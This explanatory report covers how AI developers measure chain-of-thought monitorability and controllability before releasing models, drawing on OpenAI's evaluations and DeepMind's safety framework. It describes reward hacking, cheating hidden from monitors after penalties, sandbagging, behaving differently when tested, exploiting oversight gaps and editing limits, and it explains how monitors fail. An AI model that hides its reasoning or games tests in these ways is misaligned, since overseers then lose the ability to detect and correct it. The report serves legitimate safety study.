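# Chain-of-thought monitorability and controllability in decisions to release frontier AI models

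## Chains of thought and why labs read them before release

Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well an observer can tell what an AI model did, or why, by reading the reasoning it wrote along the way. Chain-of-thought controllability is how well the model can shape that reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now report on both when they release a new model, because they use the reasoning text to catch misbehaviour, which is easier when monitorability is high. High controllability is a warning sign, since a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep incriminating steps out of it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that all three companies have disclosed that their newest models are getting harder to monitor, and that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 while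 acknowledging a substantial decrease in its monitorability.

### What the text is for

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. A model asked to multiply two long numbers, for example, may write out partial products, check them, and start over before giving the result. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a correct final answer.

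On hard tasks, a model has little alternative to writing out its reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. For each token, information passes once through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads that token on the next pass. A calculation with enough successive steps therefore has to go through the text, which serves as working memory, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). People can understand this text because models first learn from an enormous body of human writing and by default keep using words in roughly the human way. The need for working memory does not by itself guarantee that the text will be understandable.

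A monitor is a model that reads another model's reasoning, actions or both, and flags misbehaviour. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. The reasoning can contain things that the final answer would never show, because developers reward answers for looking helpful and harmless but mostly leave the reasoning ungraded. Korbak and colleagues give examples from agents that exploited flaws in their training tasks ("Let's hack") or followed instructions planted on a web page ("I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to"). After the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its CoT monitoring, which was not running at the time, would probably have caught the activity.

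Few outsiders see the full CoT because companies commonly show users a summary instead. They do this partly because competitors could train their own models on the raw text and partly because it sometimes contains dangerous information. A summary is less useful for monitoring. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that it may omit the hedging and backtracking that a monitor needs, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

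### One example, four properties

The literature uses four terms that are easy to confuse, and a hypothetical example helps to separate them. A company asks a coding agent to write a function that checks whether a password is strong enough. The agent opens the test file, finds that the tests only try strong passwords, and writes a function that always returns "true". Its chain of thought contains the line "The tests only use strong passwords, so returning true will pass."

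That line is legible because any programmer can follow it. It would be less legible if the agent had written the same thought in a private shorthand or a jumble of odd words. Legibility does not depend on whether the thought is correct or sincere.

The line is also faithful if this consideration really led to the shortcut. If the agent had written "The specification asks for something simple, so I will keep it simple", the text would be just as legible but the reason would be false. Faithfulness is hard to establish because it requires comparing the text with the computation inside the model, and Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) note in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can yet interpret that computation well enough to do this directly. Davies and Bearman describe several ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The text may justify an answer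 the model had already chosen, merely give the model room to compute while the words themselves mean little, or carry a hidden code in the choice of words.

Monitorability is whether a particular monitor that reads the text can tell that the agent cheated. The monitor could still detect the cheating despite the false sentence about the specification, provided that the agent also wrote down what it had found in the test file. A monitor can also fail regardless of the text's quality. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models judge analyses of security flaws, and gave it the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one of the models under study, the jury matched the human labels in 42% of cases, while always picking the most common label would have matched 53%.

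Controllability matters when someone adds an instruction such as "Do not mention the tests in your reasoning." A highly controllable model still takes the shortcut but leaves the tests out of its chain of thought. In its own research, OpenAI found that models mostly failed to follow such instructions, often while remarking in the chain of thought that they were failing. Controllability was somewhat higher in larger models and lower in models given more time to reason. OpenAI considered the low scores good for monitoring. A high score would not prove that a model hides anything, since it may never use its ability to control its chain of thought, but Davies and Bearman consider that ability a likely precondition for deliberate concealment.

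### The joint paper of July 2025

The paper by Korbak and colleagues is the common reference point for the commitments companies have since made or declined to make. About forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several smaller organisations signed it as individuals, so it did not bind their employers.

They give two reasons why a model's reasoning may be readable. The first is necessity, meaning that a model cannot succeed at some tasks without writing out its steps. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. A capable model could find the password shortcut without writing anything, so if its text reveals the shortcut, the reason is propensity. A model would need long planning to copy its own weights to an outside server unnoticed, so necessity should apply there.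 The distinction matters because a model that has learned that someone reads its reasoning might stop writing out the steps it doesn't need to, whereas necessity holds for as long as the task exceeds what the model can do without writing. The authors admit that they do not know whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning.

Ordinary development work could undermine both. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever reasoning produces correct answers, so heavier use of it may cause the reasoning to drift away from plain English. Developers may also grade the chain of thought directly, for instance to make it shorter or to remove offensive content. Even without such grading, training the answer to look good may make the reasoning look good too, because the same weights generate both. New architectures could also let a model reason at length in its internal numbers instead of in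 text. Recurrent depth, in which a model passes the same text through some of its layers several times, is a step in that direction.

Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to build standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results when they release a model, and weigh those results when deciding whether to train or deploy it. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became less readable late in training, or record its reasons for choosing a less readable architecture. Korbak and colleagues also accepted that grading the reasoning could improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

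This advice is sensible, but it leaves developers a lot of discretion. The paper sets no minimum level of monitorability for releasing a model, and it says more research is needed to determine when a chain of thought is monitorable enough to rely on. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded, later proposed much the same advice as industry norms in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It recommends that developers treat monitorability as a key safety feature and prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until other methods offer similar insight. It adds that other considerations may override several of these recommendations.

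### Why penalising bad thoughts can backfire

The warning against grading the reasoning rests largely on experiments that OpenAI published in March 2025. Researchers there trained an unreleased reasoning model on coding tasks and had GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, read its chain of thought. The trained model often cheated by collecting the reward for a task without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, it once built an empty imitation of Pandas, a data-analysis library, and replaced 19 project files with such dummies until every test passed. The model often stated such plans in its reasoning, and GPT-4o was better at detecting cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions.

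The researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat. This improved results somewhat, but Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* reports that the model still cheated a significant amount, and that the monitor could no longer detect it because the model had stopped writing about it.

A model under such training can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without saying so. If cheating still earns the reward for a finished task, the second option earns more reward, so reinforcement learning favors it even if the model has no desire to deceive. OpenAI's researchers advised other developers to avoid strong pressure of this kind until they understood it better.

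If a finished model's chain of thought looks clean, the model may have little to hide, or training may have removed the signs of misbehaviour. An assessor cannot tell which from the text alone and needs to know how the developer trained the model. Even a developer that never penalises reasoning may exert some of this pressure. Korbak and colleagues raise the possibility that if a developer uses the monitor to find and fix flaws in its training tasks, then over many training runs the cheating that survives may be the kind that the monitor missed.

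### Omitted hints, and METR's reply

Chains of thought can also be incomplete when no one has penalised the reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours answer A or metadata containing the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Young then tested the six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so low faithfulness is not a fixed trait of reasoning models. The measured rate also depends on how cases are classified. In Young's earlier work, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

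METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) disputes the conclusion, which many readers drew from the Anthropic result, that chains of thought are useless for oversight. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, regards the chain of thought as a scratchpad that is most informative about work the model has to do there. Using a hint that states the answer outright requires no work, so the hint's absence from the scratchpad is unsurprising.

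METR reproduced Anthropic's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then changed the test, because a model can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. On a second attempt with no hint, the model correctly answered 16 of 52 questions that it had previously got wrong. METR therefore switched to mathematics problems with whole-number answers, kept those that the model failed ten times out of ten, and wrote 131 clues, ranging from trivial ones to ones the model could decipher only by reasoning in writing. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. An automatic detector, which saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue, caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those in which it had not. The detector did almost as well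 on trivial clues, which the models often failed to mention.

The two findings are compatible. Anthropic's test shows that a developer cannot simply trust what a chain of thought says, while METR's shows that a sceptical reader can still learn from it what the model was doing. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint often makes an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful.

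There are reasons to be cautious about METR's numbers. The experimenters strongly instructed the models to use the clues, and their prompts left peculiarities in the text that probably made detection easier. Specialists spent 119 hours on prompts meant to disguise the reasoning and could not defeat the detector, but METR stresses that this does not prove that the models cannot disguise it. More seriously, the strongest result covers only tasks the model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. That set shrinks as models learn to do more without writing, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks with no chain of thought.

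### The release problem

A developer prepares a release under its safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards before use or release. When the model comes out, the developer reports its safety tests in a document called a system card. Most of these tests measure capabilities or tendencies that could hurt people, such as skill at hacking or willingness to sabotage work.

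A fall in monitorability weakens the other evidence about a model's safety. It causes no harm by itself, and it is not obvious which safeguard it should trigger. But a low score on a test of dangerous skills is reassuring only if the model tried its best, and one way to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is to look for the plan in the model's reasoning. Good behaviour in a staged scenario is weaker evidence if the model recognised the staging, which reviewers also often learn from the chain of thought. Once the model is in use, the company's monitors depend on the same text.

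All of these scores may look at least as good as the previous model's. A monitor may flag less misbehaviour in the new model because the model behaves better or because the monitor detects less of its misbehaviour, and evaluators can't tell which from the number of flags alone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore suggests that evaluators test whether the chain of thought remains a reliable signal of harmful behaviour, including when agents try to evade monitoring, and examine whether the developer's training practices have undermined its reliability.

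## How monitorability and controllability are tested

OpenAI measures the two properties with separate test suites. In the monitorability suite, a model performs a task and a monitor tries to infer something about what the model did. In the controllability suite, the model receives an instruction about its reasoning, and evaluators count how often it complies. Because a monitor cannot read steps that the model never wrote, evaluators also estimate a no-CoT time horizon, a measure of how much a model can do without writing any reasoning.

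### Establishing what the model really did

Evaluators can score a monitor only if they know the right answer to the question they ask it. When the question is about a model's reasons, they cannot look up the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations, comprising 24 task environments, that get around this problem in three ways. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, is by Melody Guan, Miles Wang, Micah Carroll and colleagues.

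In an intervention test, evaluators change one detail of the task and check whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, when asked the same multiple-choice question many times, the model might pick answer B in 20% of runs without a hint and in 80% of runs with a hint that B is correct. The monitor has to detect that the hint influenced the answer. Evaluators can't tell which individual runs it influenced, because the model would sometimes have picked B anyway. But the hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it accounts for at least three quarters of the B answers in the runs with the hint. A monitor that attributes at least that share of them to the hint gets the maximum score for detecting the influence.

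A process test uses a problem with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. Human experts list the possible routes in advance. If the model gets the right answer, it must have taken one of these routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took. The test works only if the list is complete. If the model finds a valid route that the experts missed, a monitor that describes it correctly loses points.

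In an outcome-property test, evaluators can establish the relevant fact from the result. The suite includes coding tasks with requirements meant to be impossible to meet, so a program that passes every test implies that the model cheated. The monitor has to find evidence of cheating in what the model thought or did. Labeling the model as having cheated can be wrong too, since a very capable model may find an honest solution to a task its designers thought impossible.

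Many of these tests involve no misbehaviour, and OpenAI calls them neutral. It groups the others under sycophancy (changing one's behaviour to please the user), bias, and misalignment (such as cheating or lying). Neutral tests will remain usable as models improve, whereas a cheating test yields no information about a model that never cheats. But OpenAI acknowledges that nobody knows how well neutral tests predict whether a monitor would catch real misbehaviour.

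Evaluators repeat the tests with monitors that receive different material. A CoT-only monitor receives the task inputs and the reasoning. An action-only monitor receives the inputs, the model's outputs, and its tool calls with their results. A full-context monitor receives all of this. Comparing the monitors shows how much the reasoning text helps detection, which varies with the type of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough for an action-only monitor to flag. Sandbagging is much harder to identify from actions, because a deliberately poor result can look just like an honest failure.

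None of the tests requires a complete chain of thought. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is not entirely faithful to the calculation, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow it. OpenAI therefore cares about faithfulness only to the extent that it affects monitorability.

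### The score: g-mean²

The suite's main score, g-mean², combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good runs that it clears. In a neutral test, "bad" just means that the run has the property in question, such as reliance on a hint. The score is the product of the two:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

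A monitor that catches 80 of 100 bad runs and clears 90 of 100 good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every bad run but clears no good ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

| Monitor | Bad runs flagged | Good runs cleared | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
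| Never raises a false alarm | 64% | 100% | 0.64 |

In published charts, a score of 0.25 can mean that the monitor did no better than a coin flip and got no useful information from the text.

Researchers often use a different score, F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged runs that really are bad. *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains that F1 is unsuitable here because it depends on how often the model misbehaves. The monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and clears 90% of good ones has an F1 score of 0.84 when there are 100 bad runs and 100 good ones. With 100 bad runs and 9,900 good ones, its score falls to 0.14 because false alarms far outnumber correct ones. The reasoning is equally revealing in both cases, yet F1 would make the better-behaved model look much harder to monitor. The g-mean² score is 0.72 both times, because each of its two rates is calculated from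 only the bad runs or only the good ones.

Although the score does not depend on how rare misbehaviour is, a developer needs to know this to judge whether a monitor would work in practice. If 100 runs in a million were bad, the same monitor would catch 80 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. The score also treats misses and false alarms alike. As the last two rows of the table show, a monitor that misses 36% of bad runs can score as well as one that misses 20%. *CoT monitorability* points out that this could be unacceptable where safety is at stake. A release decision should therefore rest on the two rates separately and not just on their product.

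### What OpenAI found in 2025

OpenAI applied the suite to its own reasoning models and to three outside models whose full reasoning it could read: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small model from DeepSeek. It concluded that most frontier reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and final outputs. However, monitorability was very low in Scruples, an environment that tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy.

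Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Longer reasoning gives the monitor more text to examine, and OpenAI found that it could get more by asking models follow-up questions afterwards, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". Adding this new reasoning to what the monitor saw improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning had been short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question, which suggests that the new reasoning contained information missing from the reply. OpenAI described these results as preliminary.

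Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and then changed little, though many researchers had feared a larger decline. OpenAI acknowledged that two runs are limited evidence and did not rule out a decline in much larger runs. An average over the whole suite could also hide a decline on easier tasks, where a model can stop writing out its steps without losing reward.

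The effect of model size was less reassuring. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking inside the network. OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute (the computation used in the initial phase of learning, mostly from text). It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and compared their monitorability at equal capability.

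The comparison showed that a developer could make monitoring easier by running a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. The smaller model would be slightly less capable and need more computation when it runs, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI wrote that accepting this tax might become necessary as models take on higher-stakes work.

This is one of the few findings that give developers a concrete alternative to releasing a less monitorable model, so its weaknesses matter. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one fitted the trend poorly, perhaps by chance. OpenAI also measured capability on the same kinds of tasks it used in training. A smaller model that keeps up on competition mathematics might do worse on unfamiliar work, which would make the drawback of using it larger than OpenAI measured. OpenAI also did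 not account for the time users would spend waiting for a longer chain of thought.

All of these scores also depend on the monitor. OpenAI found that more capable monitors generally did better, and that reasoning monitors improved when they reasoned for longer, especially if they had access to the chain of thought. A company that switches to a stronger monitor may therefore report a higher score for the same model. Two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same monitor with the same settings.

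### How noise gets into the scores

In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the suite's datasets and code for computing the score so that other developers could report results. It held back tests that rely on private or restricted data. The release also corrected a mistake in how the researchers had selected cases for the intervention tests.

Guan and colleagues normally sample a model 30 times with a hint and 30 times without it. They originally kept every question on which the hinted behaviour was more frequent with the hint. But even if a hint has no effect, the behaviour will be more frequent with it about half the time by chance. On those questions, the monitor loses points for failing to detect an influence that does not exist.

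Keeping only the questions with a large increase would create another bias, because some increases will be large by luck and the researchers would be using the same lucky samples to estimate the size of the effect. Guan and colleagues therefore split the samples at random. They use 60% of them, or 18 with the hint and 18 without, to decide whether to keep the question, and the rest to compute the score. A question qualifies if the increase exceeds 1.96 times its standard error, which measures how far such a figure typically varies by chance. For example, a rise from 3 to 6 hinted answers out of 18 is an increase of 17 percentage points. The threshold is about 28 points, so they would drop the question, but they would keep it if the rise were from 3 to 12.

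OpenAI also reports no score for an intervention test if fewer than 10% of its questions qualify, or for any other test with fewer than three positive cases. Three is still very few, since a monitor that catches two of three bad runs has a recall of 67%, and catching one more would raise it to 100%.

The correction changed at least one finding. In the 2025 paper, monitorability on the sandbagging test appeared to fall late in a frontier training run, which could have meant that the model was learning to hide its sandbagging. When the researchers read the samples, they found that the model had mostly just got questions wrong, often without choosing the incorrect answer that the hint suggested. Under the new rule, from roughly step 600 onwards, too few questions qualified for OpenAI to report a score.

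Better statistics do not remove errors made by the monitor. One test OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks whether an agent gets the user's consent before it acts. The models' action-only scores differed on this test, and OpenAI traced most of the difference to two Sol runs that the monitor had misjudged, partly because it had confused the order of events. On the impossible coding tasks, the monitor wrongly flagged some honest Sol runs whose reasoning mentioned temporary hacks that the model later removed. This lowered Sol's score and made Astra look better by comparison. Neither problem was visible in the averages, so a company that reports a change in monitorability should also have people read the runs behind it.

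### CoT-Control: instructions about the reasoning

In March 2026 OpenAI published CoT-Control, a test of controllability that it developed with researchers at New York University, University College London and the University of Pennsylvania. The paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a question from an established benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought. The benchmarks cover difficult exam questions, using software tools and fixing bugs in real programs. A model might have to solve a physics problem while writing its reasoning entirely in lowercase, avoiding a keyword that the problem naturally calls for, or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

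OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them had controllability scores from 0.1% to 15.4%. To help interpret these scores, OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about their final outputs. If a model can write its answer in lowercase but not its reasoning, it understands the instruction but can't control its reasoning well enough to follow it there.

In the two families of open-weight models that OpenAI compared, controllability rose with model size, but the increase tapered off among the larger models. Reinforcement learning lowered controllability. The score of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of training. This does not hold for every model, since OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not know why.

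The researchers also tried to raise the scores by changing the prompts. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning, or testing their control over it, raised the scores slightly but noticeably. An automated search for better prompts raised them on the kinds of instruction used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds, such as writing without spaces between words. This is some evidence that the low scores were not due only to poor prompts.

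CoT-Control measures a model's ability to control its reasoning, not its tendency to do so. OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would use models that already pursue bad goals and see whether they can keep those goals out of their reasoning. Such models are hard to find, so it used a proxy. Keeping every letter in lowercase demands constant attention to form, whereas hiding a motive might only require leaving out one sentence, so a model could fail the lowercase task and still hide a motive. A model could also pass the task but be unable to plan a complicated attack without revealing the plan. OpenAI presents the test as an early warning, which seems the right use for it. A sharp rise in scores is a reason to test directly whether the model can evade monitors, but a low score does not establish that it can't.

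### Why reasoning length has to match

Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor and harder for the model to control. If a comparison between models doesn't account for length, the differences it finds may reflect only how much each model writes.

Longer reasoning can make a model look less controllable because it gives the model more chances to break a rule. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking the rule in each sentence it writes. It will follow the rule throughout 20 sentences about 82% of the time, but throughout 200 sentences only about 13% of the time. A second model with the same error rate that solves problems in a tenth of the words would look about six times as controllable. A model that writes almost nothing would comply with most such rules automatically.

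A controllability percentage is hard to interpret without a length, so OpenAI plots controllability against length and compares models within the same range, for example among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. The Decoder's report on GPT-5.4 Thinking cites a score from the system card of 0.3% at a length of 10,000 characters.

Comparing the monitorability of two models at equal chain-of-thought lengths shows whether the new model's reasoning text has become less revealing than its predecessor's. But if the new model normally writes half as much, monitors in actual use will have less evidence. OpenAI therefore also compares models at the same reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before answering. A developer deciding on a release needs this second comparison at least as much, because it is closer to actual use. Matching lengths also works badly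 if the models usually write very different amounts. In the consent test, the lengths of Sol's and Astra's chains of thought barely overlapped, which left few cases to compare.

### Estimating a no-CoT time horizon

Evaluators measure a model's ability to work without written reasoning by how long the tasks it can solve take people. A 50% no-CoT time horizon of ten minutes means that the model, answering immediately, solves half of the tasks that take a person ten minutes.

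The first step is to stop the model from reasoning in text. In September 2026, independent researchers told GPT-6 Astra to give its final answer as the first token and checked that it had used no hidden reasoning tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes how they tested it on 37 benchmarks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles, chess and sabotage detection, from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*. Most of these tasks require a very short answer, so the model has no room to reason in the answer itself.

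Each task comes with an estimate of how long a person would need. The researchers correct for lucky guesses and then fit a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In its usual form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% horizon and k determines how steeply success declines. At t = h the fraction t/h equals 1, so the probability is one half. To see how uncertain h is, the researchers draw thousands of random samples from their own results, fit the curve again each time, and report the range that contains 95% of the estimates.

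A model's 50% horizon can be much longer than the tasks it completes reliably. One of the fits for Astra had a k of 0.554, a curve so shallow that the model reaches 80% success only on tasks about one twelfth as long as the 50% horizon. If that horizon were 30 minutes, the model would reach 80% success on tasks of about two and a half minutes. How reassuring this is depends on the threat, because a model that gets only one chance to evade its monitors needs high reliability, while one that can try thousands of times may not.

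The method becomes unreliable when a model succeeds at nearly everything in the suite. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite had few long tasks that it might fail. The initial fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied, the estimate fell to about 9 minutes.

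One reader objected that the fitted curve did not predict the failures assumed on the imaginary benchmarks, so other evidence had to justify them. The reply was that the curve is uninformative anyway when a model's scores are close to the maximum, and that Astra did badly on some much shorter puzzles. This makes the assumption plausible, but the result still depends on it and is not a measurement. The central estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours when the number and length of the imaginary tasks were changed. The data do support the conclusion that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than GPT-5.5, which it equalled or beat on 33 of the 37 benchmarks.

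The estimated horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Among the benchmarks that gave usable results, individual estimates for Astra ranged from 15 seconds on a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours on recognising sabotage from an agent's actions. The UK AI Security Institute based its own estimate only on competition mathematics, and warned that the figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Overseers would most like to know how long a harmful plan a model could work out without writing out its reasoning, but none of these tasks measures that directly.

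A model can do varying amounts of reasoning without writing any of it out. When the researchers appended a meaningless count from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens evidently let it do more computation, although they contained nothing a monitor could have used.

### Models that adjust their own scores

All of these tests assume that a model behaves roughly the same during testing as in ordinary use. OpenAI checked one part of this assumption by telling models to be more or less monitorable on the impossible coding tasks and measuring how often a monitor caught their cheating. The instructions made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor caught GPT-6 Astra less often when Astra was told to be less monitorable than when it was told to be more monitorable, but Astra seemed unable to raise its monitorability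 above its normal level.

A model could appear safe without raising its monitorability score. It could reason as openly as usual whenever it recognised a test and conceal its reasoning only in real use. This would require only the ability to become less monitorable. The developer would then have an accurate score for the tests but far too much confidence in its monitors.

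## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: what their frameworks say about readable reasoning

Google DeepMind wrote chain-of-thought monitoring into its safety framework in February 2025, five months before the joint paper by Korbak and colleagues. It also described the point at which this monitoring would no longer be enough. The current version of the framework, from April 2026, still mentions monitoring but has no specific provision for a model whose reasoning people cannot monitor.

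### From two levels to one

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels, which are abilities that could create a heightened risk of severe harm if the company added no safeguards. Most of them concern misuse, such as help with cyberattacks. Version 2.0 (2025) added a section on deceptive alignment, which DeepMind defined as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. The section set two levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out steps towards a goal.

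A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Situational awareness here means the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in, and stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight. For Level 1 models, DeepMind called an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought "an effective mitigation". A model reaches Level 2 when DeepMind cannot detect or rule out the danger even with a monitor reading the model's outputs and scratchpad. DeepMind wrote "Future work" for Level 2 in its table of safeguards.

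Version 2.0 also explained how to tell whether a model had reached Level 2. The developer could argue that the model was below Level 1 and so could not substantially undermine human control. Failing that, it could argue that its monitoring would catch malicious behaviour. It could support this second argument with a control evaluation, in which a red team tests whether the safeguards would hold if the model were trying to subvert them. If neither argument worked, the model counted as Level 2. This made monitorability part of the rule, because a monitor could fail the evaluation for any reason, including that the model's reasoning had turned into gibberish.

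DeepMind was much vaguer about the consequences, and none of the provisions on them obliged it to withhold a model. It wrote that "additional mitigations may be warranted" once a model could reason effectively in ways that nobody could monitor. Under a more general clause, its response "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold if the available safeguards might not be sufficient. DeepMind added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

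In September 2025, DeepMind loosened even these provisions in version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*. It called monitoring "one possible mitigation" and the whole section "illustrative only". It kept both levels but dropped the procedure for deciding when a model had reached Level 2.

Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which DeepMind published on April 17, 2026, replaced both levels with a single Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. The new level's definition matches the old Level 1 almost word for word, but DeepMind moved the ability to a lower class of risk, from a critical level, which marks a risk of severe harm, to a tracked level, which marks a risk of significant harm. DeepMind also dropped Level 2 and the sentence about reasoning that cannot be monitored.

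The new version is firmer in one way. When a model reaches the tracked level, DeepMind commits to periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk. If it judges the risk from internal use unacceptable without additional safeguards, "such as chain-of-thought monitoring", it will apply them. An internal governance body must also accept the remaining risk before the company releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work, such as building security infrastructure.

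These obligations are real but procedural. DeepMind decides how much risk is acceptable, and it may accept a model because it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies in question. It requires a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low) only at critical levels. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

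DeepMind's researchers have continued to work on the problem that Level 2 described. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (gdmalignment, 2026), the company's safety team argues that keeping reasoning transparent for longer would help people study powerful systems, investigate failures and build better monitors. DeepMind also wants to look for signs of deception in the network's internal activations, a proposed safeguard that does not depend on the text, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue* (2026). The framework does not require this safeguard.

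### Gemini 3 Pro: the stealth tests

DeepMind applied version 3.0 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results from two sets of challenges that its researchers had published earlier that year. In the stealth challenges, the model has to achieve a devious goal without arousing suspicion. In one, it works as a customer-support agent and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To score well, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit the gaps.

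The situational awareness challenges test whether the model can reason about its own setup. In one, a configuration file limits how much the model can write at a time, but the task needs a longer output. The model can succeed only if it notices the limit and edits the file.

Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached Level 1, and then ruled out Level 2 because it is strictly higher. That is logically sound, but it means DeepMind could rule out Level 2 without testing whether a monitor would catch the model.

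Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind's experts agreed that users might encounter this in rare situations, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind judged the model acceptable for release because it had reached none of the critical levels. DeepMind had set no explicit acceptance criteria for misalignment, so a worse result on the misalignment tests would not have automatically blocked the release.

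DeepMind also ran automated checks for sandbagging, and people read transcripts from the misalignment tests. They found no sandbagging, but they did find subtle examples of Gemini 3 Pro indicating that it knew it was in an artificial environment. So even this verdict about capability depended partly on text that people could read and trust.

### Scoring legibility and coverage

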